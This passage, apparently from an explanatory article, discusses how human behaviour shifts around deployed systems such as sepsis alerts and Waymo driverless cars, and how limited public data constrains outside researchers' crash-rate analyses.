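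The people around a system also change their behaviour. Staff who receive too many sepsis alerts may respond more slowly to all of them, so a model could save fewer lives in its second year than in its first. Other drivers may learn to leave more room behind a cautious driverless car. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into human drivers' cars, but crash reports can't show whether Waymo's driving or other drivers' caution was responsible.

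Outside researchers can check only the records that operators release. Federal rules require companies to report driverless crashes, but not the distance their cars travel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox. Even for Waymo, IIHS researchers had to read and classify the crash reports by hand, which Teoh and colleagues say will be unsustainable as the fleets grow.
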